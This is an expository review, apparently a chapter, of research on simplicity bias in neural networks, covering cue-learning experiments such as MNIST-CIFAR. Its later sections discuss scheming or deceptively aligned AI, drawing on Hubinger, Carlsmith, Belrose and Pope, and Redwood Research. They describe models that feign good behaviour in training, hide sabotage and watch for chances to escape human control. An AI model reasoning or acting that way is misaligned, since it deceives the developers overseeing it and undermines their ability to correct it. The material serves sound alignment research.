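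The objective may not determine which cue a network relies on, even when one cue is more accurate. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on strings of bits with an easy cue, which a single layer could compute, and a hard one, which needed several layers. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was right 80% of the time and the hard one 90%.

The two-part code can explain this result only through L(p). The hard cue saves about 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits over the 256 training examples, so the easy cue should win if its model is more than 65 bits shorter. When two cues predict equally well, L(p) alone determines which one wins, however much data there is. Gradient starvation is incomplete in the same way, since it explains why the first cue learned can prevent the network from learning another, but not which cue is learned first. In Pezeshki and colleagues' theory,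 a feature's strength depends partly on how the untrained network responds to the data.

Networks can also reconstruct their inputs equally well using very different features. Balestriero and LeCun found that networks with the same reconstruction error could differ in classification accuracy from 50% to almost 90% on a set of ten classes. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the objective and the data alone set the bias. They determine how much each feature reduces the loss and when the signal for learning it runs out, but the architecture and the optimiser help determine which feature the network learns first.

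## Whether training choices can move a network off the simplest cue

One way to test these views is to train a network on data where a simple cue and a more complex one each predict every label, then change one training choice at a time and check whether the network starts to use the more complex cue. If a view correctly identifies a factor that determines the bias, changing that factor should change which cue the network uses.

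### A digit joined to a photograph

Shah and colleagues built the best-known task of this kind, MNIST-CIFAR, named after its two source image collections. Each picture joins a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. The digit is the simpler cue, but the photograph is nearly enough to identify the class, as a GoogLeNet network reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

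To find out which half of the picture a trained network uses, the researchers replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of another picture chosen at random, so that the replaced half gave no information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50% with random digits but stays the same with random photographs, the network uses only the digit. They also compared the network's raw outputs before and after the replacement, in case the photograph affected its confidence without changing its answers.

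Four image networks with different architectures all relied on the digit alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the classes, they scored between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were random and 1.00 when the photographs were random. Changing the photographs barely affected their raw outputs. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result.

The researchers tested most other training choices on artificial data, usually lists of 50 numbers. One number was a linear cue, positive for one class and negative for the other. The rest were "slab" cues, where the two classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a network needs several thresholds to tell them apart. The researchers tried three optimisers with four activation functions each, two strengths of weight decay, dropout rates of 5% and 10%, and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. When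 the simplest cue was randomised, the networks always scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. One wide network used the single linear cue and ignored 249 slab cues.

Adversarial training alters each training input within a set limit to mislead the network as much as possible. On the joined pictures, it raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to at least 98%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photograph. A network that uses both cues is harder to mislead, because an attacker has to change both, so adversarial training might have been expected to work better.

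In a version with artificial data, networks could resist attacks up to a size of 0.30 by combining ten simple cues, but needed ten complex cues as well to resist larger attacks. They learned to resist attacks of 0.25. When they were trained against attacks above 0.30, their accuracy fell to 50%, although the same amount of data was enough to learn the complex cues in ordinary training.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks with different random starts, helped only when the cues were equally simple, because the networks then relied on different cues. When one cue was simpler but right only 75% of the time, every network relied on it, and an ensemble of ten was no more accurate than a single network.

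A newer penalty has not solved the problem either. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on the joined pictures with a penalty on effective degree, their measure of how much a network's output bends between pairs of inputs. With random digits, accuracy was 48.05% without the penalty and 47.95% with it. With random photographs, it was 99.85% without the penalty and 99.90% with it. The same kind of penalty can change what a network learns, since it raised accuracy on an ordinary set of photographs from 87.8% to 90.8%, but penalizing complexity does not favour the more complex of two cues.

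### Why the simple cue wins so completely

Shah and colleagues proved a result for networks with one hidden layer, which explains how one cue can keep a network from using another. In their example, the linear cue is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The slab cue is +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. Both predict the label perfectly, but the slab cue averages zero in both classes.

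The network starts with small weights and, like the single unit that Refinetti and colleagues analysed, first learns from differences between averages. The weight on the linear cue therefore grows by about the same amount at every step. Updates to the weight on the slab cue are proportional to that weight's own size, which is tiny. The proof uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1. With step size η, the linear cue brings the margin to 1 in about 4/η steps. In that time, the upper limit on the slab weight grows by a factor of at most (1 + η/4)^(4/η), which is less than 3. Training then stops with the slab weight still close to its starting value.

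*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* analyzes extremely wide networks trained with cross-entropy on cues that are independent of one another within each class. It proves that, under some technical conditions, training that converges reaches the solution with the largest margin for a given total size of weights. If only one cue is linear and it separates the classes widely enough, that solution uses only the linear cue, no matter how many complex cues would also be enough to classify the data.

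Learning speed and weight size therefore favour the same cue in these tasks. Nearly every view is consistent with a network relying on the digit, so the useful evidence comes from what happens when a training choice changes.

### Information that does not reach the output

A network can carry information about the photograph without using it in its answers. Yunis trained small four-layer networks on the joined pictures. The two strongest directions in the first layer's weights detected digits, and the photograph contributed little to them. At this stage the networks' answers hardly depended on the photographs, but a linear probe on the combined middle layers of five networks still distinguished cars from trucks 65% of the time, where chance is 50%.

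A layer can encode a cue that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer has two units, with activity h₁ = D and h₂ = 0.3P, where D is +1 or −1 depending on the digit and P is +1 or −1 depending on the photograph. If the network's output is 5h₁ + 0h₂, changing the photograph changes h₂ but not the output. A probe that reads only h₂ still identifies the photograph every time.

The 65% figure is only weak evidence that training taught these networks anything about vehicles. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape even from untrained networks, because random weights preserve some of the information in the pixels.

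### When the simple cue makes mistakes

If the simple cue is sometimes wrong, a network that relies on it alone will make errors, and learning other cues would reduce them. Shah and colleagues tested whether networks do learn other cues in this case, using data with a linear cue that was right 95% of the time and 49 slab cues that were always right. They trained six networks on 40,000 examples and tried 180 combinations of SGD settings for each. Even with the best settings, the networks used only the linear cue and reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new examples. Without the linear cue, the same kinds of network learned the slab cues and reached about 100%.

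The networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data, more than the linear cue alone could provide. They reduced the remaining error by memorising examples, not by learning a slab cue.

This result counts against the idea that networks choose the shortest description. In this dataset, the linear cue gives no information about 10% of the examples, so their labels take one bit each to encode, or 4,000 bits in total. The slab rule, which has six thresholds along one direction in a 50-dimensional space, should take far fewer bits to write down. It is therefore the shorter description overall, but SGD did not find it.

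Paren found more flexible behaviour in October 2026, using parity over a hidden half of the input bits. Each dataset contained one or more of these features, with varying length and accuracy. With at least 80,000 examples of a task with two features, both transformers and simple fully connected networks learned to use the more accurate one. For instance, they could switch from an 8-bit feature with 85% accuracy to a 12-bit feature with 100% accuracy. Neither feature in this task was linear, so the simpler one lacked the early advantage of a linear cue.

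A harder task combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both fully connected networks and transformers fitted about 99.9% of the training data but generally failed to use the reliable feature when it was ten or more bits long. If the short features err independently, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time, so the networks must have memorised many of the other examples. When every batch contained fresh examples, which made memorising impossible, the fully connected networks improved in every version of the task, while the transformers often did worse.

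The two kinds of network also differed when there was only one feature to learn. Transformers did better than fully connected networks with wrong labels but worse with long features. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity, transformers scored 50.1% on new examples after 10,000 steps and 100% after 100,000, so a failure to learn a complex feature in these experiments could mean that training had stopped too early.

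Paren's comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. The transformers had a lower learning rate and about 35 times as many parameters as fully connected networks of the same relative width, and only the transformers used dropout and weight decay.

### Starting with simple rules

The order of the examples can matter even when the examples stay the same. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared how people and small networks learned a rule with exceptions. The 207 participants sorted drawings of bugs as good or bad. The eight possible bugs varied in body pattern, antennae and wings. Sorting by one property, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them and the wrong answer for the other two.

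Every participant saw 240 examples in five blocks, with the same total number of exceptions. One group saw no exceptions in the first block and more in each later block, until exceptions made up half of the last. A second group saw the same mixture throughout, and a third saw the first group's proportions in reverse. The researchers then trained a separate network on each participant's exact sequence. The table gives the percentage of each group that followed both the rule and its exceptions in the final test.

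| Order of examples | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions removed gradually | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The gap of ten percentage points between the first two groups of networks could be due to chance, since the groups contained only 72 and 63 networks. But the gradual introduction of exceptions improved accuracy on them in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise tested. The researchers chose the main combination to match human accuracy, so the close resemblance between people and networks partly reflects that choice.

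Rubruck and colleagues explain the benefit as a kind of unlearning. A network that learns the simple rule first stops representing the other properties strongly. Those properties then produce little activity and therefore weak gradients, so they are hard to recover. A growing share of exceptions strengthens the signal for recovering them. In support of this explanation, networks whose activity was more compressed at the start benefited more from this order, as did people who had first practised on simpler tasks.

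Another possible reason is that the first group had seen the most exceptions just before the test. This probably explains part of the result, and the researchers suggest that the third group overwrote exceptions it had learned early. However, the first group also did better on the bugs that followed the rule, which recent practice on exceptions would not explain.

Training on the complex feature first is sometimes a better way to get a network to use it than starting with the simple rule. Shah and colleagues first trained networks on slab cues alone and then added a linear cue. These networks came to use the linear cue as well, but still depended partly on the slabs. When the researchers mixed the trained weights with random ones, and the random ones made up more than half, the later training led back to the linear cue alone. The bug task favours the opposite order because it requires both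 the simple rule and its exceptions, whereas a slab cue is sufficient by itself, so learning it first reduces the need for the linear cue.

Paren found that a curriculum that varies how often examples repeat, rather than how complex they are, can speed up learning. Transformers learned parity best when they trained on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of the steps and on all of it afterwards.

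### Searching for different solutions

Some methods train several networks in turn and push each new one away from the features that earlier ones used. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* proposes OrthoP, which identifies the input directions a network depends on, removes them from the data, and trains another network on what remains. Combining the networks made image classifiers more robust to random noise in the images.

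Yunis applied a similar idea to every layer. After each round of training, the method records the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix, then trains a new network that cannot use any of the directions recorded so far.

To measure the effect, Yunis swapped the classes in one half of each test picture, such as by replacing cars with trucks. A network that relies only on that half then gets every answer wrong. In early rounds, swapping the digits led to an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs made almost no difference. In late rounds, swapping the photographs led to an error rate of more than 60%.

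The method achieved this large shift by taking the digit away until, by the late rounds, the networks could use only its fine details. By then, they also made more errors on normal test pictures. The probe's accuracy on the photographs rose from 65% to 69%, but the later figure varied by about four points, so the gain is uncertain. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives weaker directions relatively larger updates, did not make the networks use the photographs.

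The method did not carry over well to larger networks. Yunis trained image classifiers on one large collection and used a linear probe to test their features on another:

- **One network four times as wide:** 25.1% accuracy.
- **An ensemble with different random starts:** 29.8%.
- **An ensemble trained with blocked directions:** 30.4%, about the same as random starts.
- **An ensemble trained with a similarity penalty:** 35.7%.

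If an earlier network treated two pictures as alike, the similarity penalty discourages a new network from doing the same. Blocking directions probably failed because a network can rearrange the same features along new directions.

For language models, no method clearly beat random starts. Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple stories and tested them on an encyclopedia written in simple English. The prediction error was 7.68 with random starts and 7.65 with the best alternative, a difference within the variation between runs. The similarity penalty made the models' internal activity look different but barely changed how they predicted the next token. Penalizing similar outputs gave no clear gain, and neither did giving extra weight to tokens that an earlier model had predicted poorly.

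Other methods need information that may not be available. Some train networks to disagree with each other on unlabelled examples from the new conditions, which requires knowing those conditions in advance. Others give more weight to examples that an earlier network got wrong, but a network that classifies the joined pictures by their digit gets almost none wrong.

### Where each view predicted wrongly

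Ordinary changes to the optimiser, weight decay and dropout had no measurable effect when a linear cue was present. Blocking the simple cue had the largest effect of the choices tested here, and starting from a network that already used the complex cue helped partially. Longer training and more data helped when networks using the simple cue still made errors. The order of examples changed the share of successful learners by 10 to 12 percentage points for networks and 21 to 25 for people, compared with a constant mixture.

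The architecture view correctly predicts that many different networks will prefer simple cues, and learned activation functions can change which cue a network uses. But the view treats the course of training as a minor detail, and two results count against that. A network that had started with the slab cues kept using them in part, and whether a transformer learned a parity depended on training it ten times longer. Neither result would be expected if only the share of weight settings mattered.

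Several of the best networks in the experiment with the 95% cue had no weight decay, yet they ignored the slab cues as completely as those trained with it. This is evidence against the view that weight penalties set the bias, because a weaker penalty should then produce a weaker preference. Defenders of that view can reply that cross-entropy already leads some networks to the solution with the largest margin for their weight size, so an explicit penalty adds little. On that account, the bias comes from the objective and the optimiser, and weight decay has a much smaller role than it does in grokking.

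Dropout should encourage a network to rely on several cues, but it did not do so here. One likely reason is that a network can compute the same simple cue in several hidden units, which makes it robust to losing some of them without learning any other cue. The dropout rates were also low, so higher rates, or dropout applied to the inputs, might still have an effect.

The view that the objective and the data determine the bias explains the results best when both cues are perfect, because the simple cue then leaves almost nothing to learn. But it wrongly implies that any remaining error will teach the network a better cue. With the 95% linear cue, the network memorised the exceptions instead, and under strong adversarial training it learned nothing. Remaining errors seem to move a network to a complex feature only when that feature is easier to learn than the exceptions are to memorise, and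 when training lasts long enough for the network to learn it.

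## The arguments over whether simplicity favours deceptive models

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, inductive bias determines which one a model learns, as it does with colour and shape. Some researchers argue that a bias towards simplicity would favour models that behave well in training only to pursue some other goal later. Others reply that such models would be only slightly simpler, or that the argument misuses probability. Both sides rely mainly on theory, because there is no accepted way to measure a goal's complexity in bits.

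### Three models with the same score

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and gives each program a score that accurately reflects whether it works. The model can make plans, and it knows that it is in training. Three kinds of model could get equally high scores:

- **A model with the intended goal** aims to write working software.
- **A reward-seeker** aims for a high score, and writes working software because it expects that to earn one.
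- **A schemer** has a different long-term goal, such as increasing the world's supply of gold coins. It writes working software so that training won't change this goal and the company will deploy it, which would give it a better chance to pursue the goal.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) reserves the term "schemer" for a model that aims for reward in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model needs situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own training. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training pushes the model to earn reward. Finally, behaving well in training has to be a good way to gain power. If training would change the model's goal anyway, or if the model will probably never escape human control, it has little reason to scheme.

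A model can also score well without taking its training into account, if it pursues an unintended goal that happens to produce the right behaviour. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it need not involve deception.

### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, starts from an example much like the coloured shapes. Training would favour schemers, Hubinger argues, for the same reason that it favours colour over shape. The argument has five premises:

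1. Every model that scores well understands what its developers want. Hubinger assumes that developers keep adding training examples that expose any misunderstanding.
2. Many goals lead to good behaviour. A model that plans, understands its training and has almost any long-term goal will work out that it should play along for now.
3. The models differ only in their goals. Each consists of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and a goal, and they all need roughly the same knowledge and planning ability.
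4. Some long-term goals take fewer bits to specify than the intended goal.
5. Training favours the model with the shortest description.

By the third premise, a model's description length is

L(model) = L(knowledge) + L(planning) + L(goal)

and only the last term varies. A schemer can have the shortest long-term goal there is, so it has the lowest total. The more complicated the task, the more bits the intended goal takes, while the schemer's goal stays the same length. For a simple objective such as predicting the next token, the intended goal may be short too. This is Hubinger's main reason for thinking that training on text prediction alone is less likely to produce schemers.

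An aligned model could also save bits by storing a pointer to the goal instead of the whole goal. Hubinger compares this to a duckling, which follows the first thing it sees instead of hatching with a full description of its mother. A pointer such as "whatever the developers want" is shorter than a list of everything they want. But it has to pick out the right thing in every case, and many similar pointers, such as "whatever this person says", don't.

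In the talk, Hubinger mainly compares schemers with aligned models because he considers reward-seekers unlikely. He argues that reward is hard to define in terms of the things a model knows about, and that developers could add examples in which the recorded reward differs from what they want.

As evidence for the fifth premise, Hubinger cites grokking and the match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. Both results come from small networks on tasks with a simple solution. Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% cue showed that even in small networks, SGD does not always find the shortest description.

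Hubinger explains why it matters how strongly training favours schemers, but does not estimate the strength. If the aligned model is 10 bits behind, it is about a thousand times less likely, and a modest change such as combining several models might make up the difference. A gap of 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training.

### How much complexity a schemer saves

Carlsmith agrees that a schemer can have a simpler goal, but thinks the advantage is probably very small. Part of the problem is defining "simple". Hubinger uses the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm, which depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every length by at most a constant, but Carlsmith points out that it is unclear whether that constant is small enough to ignore. If two goals differ by only 50 bits, changing the language could reverse which one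 counts as simpler.

Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm, because SGD has a limited number to work with. People also sometimes call a model "simple" just because it is probable. Training favours simple models by definition in that sense, so this is not evidence about whether it favours schemers.

Simplicity could affect training in two ways. A simpler goal might free parameters for other uses and so earn the model more reward. Alternatively, SGD might favour simple models even when they earn no extra reward, as the bound on random functions might suggest. Carlsmith finds the effect on reward more convincing and estimates its size for a model with a trillion parameters. If the model uses 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer whose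 goal needed only one parameter would then save about a millionth of the network.

Even that figure is too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its developers want in order to imitate it. A schemer could use fewer parameters only in linking its choices to a concept it already has. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, an intended goal of average complexity would need at most 50 more parameters than the simplest alternative, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

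This objection is strong if simplicity matters only because it saves parameters, since saving 50 parameters could hardly affect the reward. It is weaker if SGD favours simple models directly. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, 50 extra bits make it about 10¹⁵ times less likely.

Carlsmith observes, however, that if simplicity were decisive, SGD should give a schemer the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins would secretly aim to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most accounts of scheming the goal is instead related to the training task. But if relevance to training makes a goal easier to learn, it also favours the intended goal and the goal of getting reward, which are especially relevant.

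### Short programs and fast programs

A program can be short without being fast. A short program can calculate the billionth digit of π, but it takes a long time to run. A program that stores the first billion digits is much longer but can look up any of them almost instantly. A learner that prefers short programs would choose the first, and one that prefers fast programs the second.

A schemer also has a short description, for a similar reason. It doesn't need to store the intended goal as its own, because it can work out what its developers want whenever it acts. The result appears in the network's activations, not its weights. But this reasoning takes computation, so even Hubinger accepts that a preference for speed counts against schemers.

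In Carlsmith's account, a schemer needs extra reasoning to work out that behaving well serves its goal and to keep checking whether it can escape human control. The checking may be the harder part, since developers can catch schemers by creating fake opportunities to escape. A schemer that sabotages its work in the meantime also has to hide the sabotage, but it could avoid this by waiting until it can escape.

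To estimate how much computation the schemer's extra reasoning uses, Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of them, the schemer has about 0.1% less computation left for the task. By the earlier estimate, its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the lost computation probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

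These percentages measure different resources, so their ratio doesn't settle the question. Suppose training favours the model with the lowest value of

L + cT

where L is the model's length in bits, T is the number of steps it takes, and c is the cost of one step in bits. A schemer that saves 50 bits and takes ten extra steps has the lower total only if c is below 5. Nobody knows the value of c for a large model, or whether training makes a trade-off of this form.

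The schemer's extra reasoning could also take fewer steps than Carlsmith estimates. A network can do some reasoning in parallel with its other work, and a model with memory doesn't have to decide to behave well every time it acts. But the reasoning might need its own parameters, which would increase the schemer's length as well as its running time.

Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on a preference for speed, because it would make models worse. In an experiment with language models trained to translate, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data, and larger networks did better. Hubinger takes this as evidence that good generalisation comes from short programs and not fast ones. The evidence is difficult to interpret because Hubinger uses the number of parameters as a measure of speed, while Carlsmith uses the number of parameters an algorithm needs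 as a measure of simplicity. In an ordinary network, adding parameters also adds computation, so comparing networks of different sizes doesn't separate a preference for speed from a preference for simplicity.

Developers could instead reward a model for using as little reasoning as possible on each input, for example by favouring short written chains of thought. Hubinger expects this to discourage deception on easy inputs but not necessarily on hard ones, where the model already needs a lot of reasoning.

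The savings in computation and parameters may both be too small to matter. Carlsmith notes that saving 0.1% of the computation or 0.0001% of the parameters could easily matter less than developers' choices about when to stop training or how much space to give a model to write out its reasoning.

### The order in which a model learns

Comparing finished models makes sense only if training can reach whichever one it favours. If an early goal can become fixed, what the model learns first may matter more than simplicity or speed. Some evidence suggests that early differences last. Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after further training on the same data. Shah and colleagues' networks also kept using a complex cue, at least in part, if they had learned it first.

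Hubinger describes one way a schemer could form. Early in training, a model learns proxies, which are rough goals that usually lead to the right behaviour. For example, a model meant to collect gold coins might aim for round gold things. Training improves both the model's goals and its knowledge of the world, but correcting the goals brings less benefit as they get closer to correct. At some point the model's knowledge of what its developers want is more accurate than its goals.

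Training could close that gap by correcting the goal, but Hubinger argues that it would be easier to make the goal long-term. A model whose long-term goal is round gold things has a reason to use everything it knows about what its developers want, so its score rises at once. After that, its score would be the same whether its goal was gold things or paperclips, so training would put almost no pressure on the goal to change. A regulariser could still change it, but a model with no long-term goal would lose its reason to behave well.

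In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a chapter of the same report, Carlsmith raises two objections to this account. First, SGD changes weights in small steps that improve the score, so to turn "gold things in this episode" into "gold things for ever", the intermediate versions probably have to score better too. A goal that reaches only slightly beyond the episode may give the model no reason to scheme, in which case it wouldn't improve the score. Second, the intended goal may be just as close, since training has already brought the model to "round gold things", and "gold coins" is only a small correction away.

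Scheming could also begin in a model that already has a long-term goal when it learns that it is in training. The model might then start behaving well to protect that goal. Developers could try to prevent this by training away such goals before the model has situational awareness. Carlsmith warns that developers may not know when a model gains this awareness, and that a model trained on large amounts of text may already be close to it.

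The order matters less if SGD favours one finished model strongly enough over the other. It could then slowly turn an early schemer into a reward-seeker because the reward-seeker is faster, or turn a reward-seeker into a schemer because the schemer's goal is simpler. Carlsmith thinks that perhaps the strongest argument against scheming is that SGD would favour a model without the schemer's extra reasoning and that training would eventually reach it.

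### Counting goals

What Carlsmith calls the counting argument is closely related to the argument from simplicity but can be stated without reference to simplicity. On this argument, an aligned model or a reward-seeker needs a fairly specific goal to score well, whereas a schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal. More schemers than non-schemers therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

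Carlsmith does not endorse this strict version, because SGD may be more likely to select some models than others. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food will still choose a Mexican restaurant. Even if schemers outnumber non-schemers 2¹⁰⁰ to one, training could produce a non-schemer. If each training step can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps can favour the non-schemer only if it is better by SGD's standards, for instance because it needs less reasoning than a schemer.

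Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument, in which there are many ways to become a schemer, so the possibility of scheming should be taken seriously unless there is good reason to expect otherwise.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

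19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems, yet the network learned to answer new problems correctly.

Training can also find solutions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, although their weights were often close to those of a network that ordinary SGD had trained to 98.5% accuracy.

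Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how the possibilities are divided up. For a die, treating the six faces as equally likely gives each a one-in-six chance, but treating every orientation in space as equally likely implies that the die would often come to rest balanced on a corner.

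They also dispute Hubinger's third premise. A model that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep knowledge and skills that its current task doesn't use, and networks usually do better when all their parts specialise in one task. On this view, a goal is often a convenient description of many learned habits, so there may be no separate goal for training to select. Carlsmith replies that people do represent some goals explicitly, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and that a capable AI might do the same. That is possible, but it does not show that the goal could be replaced without affecting the rest of the network.

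Belrose and Pope add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. The strength of this argument depends on how often the cue appears. A rule that outputs 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1 has an average sensitivity of 20/2¹⁹, or about 0.00004, because flipping a bit almost never changes the output. A model that misbehaves only in very rare situations may therefore have low average sensitivity, even though its behaviour changes sharply then.

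Carlsmith's main reply is that the failure of one counting argument does not refute the others. Someone who knows only that a town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses might guess that Bob went to the cinema. Learning that Bob played golf instead would be little evidence of which restaurant he chose. Similarly, the fact that SGD avoids overfitting is evidence against scheming only if overfitting models and schemers share some property that SGD avoids. Belrose and Pope have not identified such a property, and if it is complexity, the question is again whether schemers are simpler.

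Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals is not enough to predict what training will produce. But this also removes a reason for confidence that training will avoid schemers, since the probability of getting one then depends on what SGD favours.

### Weighting goals by their length

Counting and simplicity are two parts of the same calculation. Suppose each goal g has a weight of 2^(−L(g)), where L(g) is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a whole class of goals is then

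W = Σ 2^(−L(g))

If the intended goal takes 30 bits, a single 40-bit goal has 1/1,024 of its weight, so 1,024 different 40-bit goals together weigh the same as the intended goal. A single 20-bit goal would outweigh the intended goal by 1,024 to one. The total weight of a group of goals therefore depends on both how many there are and how long each one is.

The balance depends on how strongly training favours short goals. If each extra bit reduced a goal's weight to a quarter, the 1,024 longer goals together would have only 1/1,024 of the intended goal's weight. The shortest goals would dominate, which leads to predictions like the one about hydrogen. If each extra bit reduced the weight only to two-thirds, longer goals could dominate, because the number of possible strings doubles with each bit.

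In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes used an unfinished specification to explain the link between a specification's length and the number of goals it covers. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if nothing fills the gap, whatever is in the computer's memory becomes the goal. The shorter specification covers many possible goals because it leaves bits free. Byrnes argues that a count weighted this way does not imply that networks will overfit.

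The addition example supports this. A network that memorised its training data could give any answer to other problems, but it would have to store 992 sums of about 14.3 bits each, or about 14,200 bits. A program that adds two numbers is far shorter, so under the halving rule it outweighs all the memorising tables combined. A weighted count therefore predicts that the network will generalise.

For a schemer, suppose the intended goal takes g more bits to specify than leaving the goal open, and the schemer's extra reasoning takes m bits of code. If almost any goal would do, the odds of a schemer against an aligned model are roughly

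2^(g − m)

With g = 50 and m = 0, the schemer is about 10¹⁵ times more likely than the aligned model. If m is 60 instead, the aligned model is about a thousand times more likely. Byrnes argues that an AI powerful enough to worry about must already be able to plan and deceive, which would make m small. But an AI can have these abilities without using them in every decision, so m need not be zero. The parallel with overfitting does not provide a value for g or m.

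### Reward-seekers and unused reasoning

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that even if a schemer is simpler than a model with the intended goal, a reward-seeker may be just as simple as the schemer. A reward-seeker is one kind of "fitness-seeker", Redwood's term for any model that directly pursues reward, deployment or something similar that would help its behaviour survive training. Schemers and reward-seekers both have a single goal that applies in every situation. A schemer also has to check that seeking reward still serves its long-term goal, and stop if it does not. In training the answer is always to continue, so the reasoning needed to do anything else goes unused and might gradually disappear.

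Weight decay is one way this could happen, but only for weights that nothing else uses. If a schemer looks for opportunities using the same planning ability it uses to write software, training on software tasks will maintain that ability. So the argument is strongest if scheming needs its own machinery.

Carlsmith describes a related possibility in which a schemer stores the conclusion "do well in training" to avoid working it out each time. SGD could then strengthen that conclusion and remove the long-term goal behind it, leaving a model that just aims to do well.

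Redwood Research's argument is a good reason not to conclude from simplicity alone that training will produce a schemer, because the schemer's most direct competitor, the reward-seeker, is also misaligned. The outcome could still be dangerous, since a reward-seeker might try to take control of its reward, and developers who train away the visible signs of reward-seeking could end up with a schemer or with a model that seeks deployment whatever the consequences.

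### Premises that experiments could test

Published estimates of the risk differ greatly. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods will behave well in substantial part because it is scheming. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the probability of deception below 1%, and Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less for scheming that nobody intended. The estimates differ partly because Carlsmith's figure applies only to models that have coherent goals and situational awareness, whereas Belrose and Pope doubt that goals of the required kind will form.

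How to assign probabilities without evidence is a philosophical question, and the arithmetic of weighted goals follows from its assumptions. The other premises are empirical, and each suggests something to look for:

| Premise | Observation that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Models keep their goals separate from their planning ability | Whether a small change inside a model makes it pursue a different goal just as competently |
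| Good behaviour protects a model's goal | Whether the goals of models that deliberately play along still change with further training |
| The intended goal takes more bits to specify, even if the model already has the concept | How many examples the same model needs to adopt goals based on simple and complex concepts |
| Training favours short programs over fast ones | Which of two equally accurate rules a network learns when one is shorter and the other needs fewer steps |
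| An early goal can become fixed | Whether teaching a model about its training earlier or later changes its final goal |
| Unused reasoning wastes away | Whether a planted rule for misbehaving survives long training in which its trigger never appears |
| A schemer's extra reasoning lowers its score | Whether models trained to scheme do worse than otherwise similar models when they have less time to reason |

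## Which goals small trained agents learn

Small game-playing agents are practical for testing how training selects goals, because researchers can set the reward exactly and retrain an agent hundreds of times. Each agent is a network that receives a picture of a game and chooses a move, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights so that it earns more reward. In these experiments, an agent's goal is whatever it reliably moves towards. If two goals earn the same reward in training, a simplicity bias should favour the one that depends on the simpler cue.

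### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

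Counting the coins an agent collects can hide its failure to learn to seek them, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have got more coins because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often if just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to collect them wherever they appeared. In a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner needed more variation. It kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

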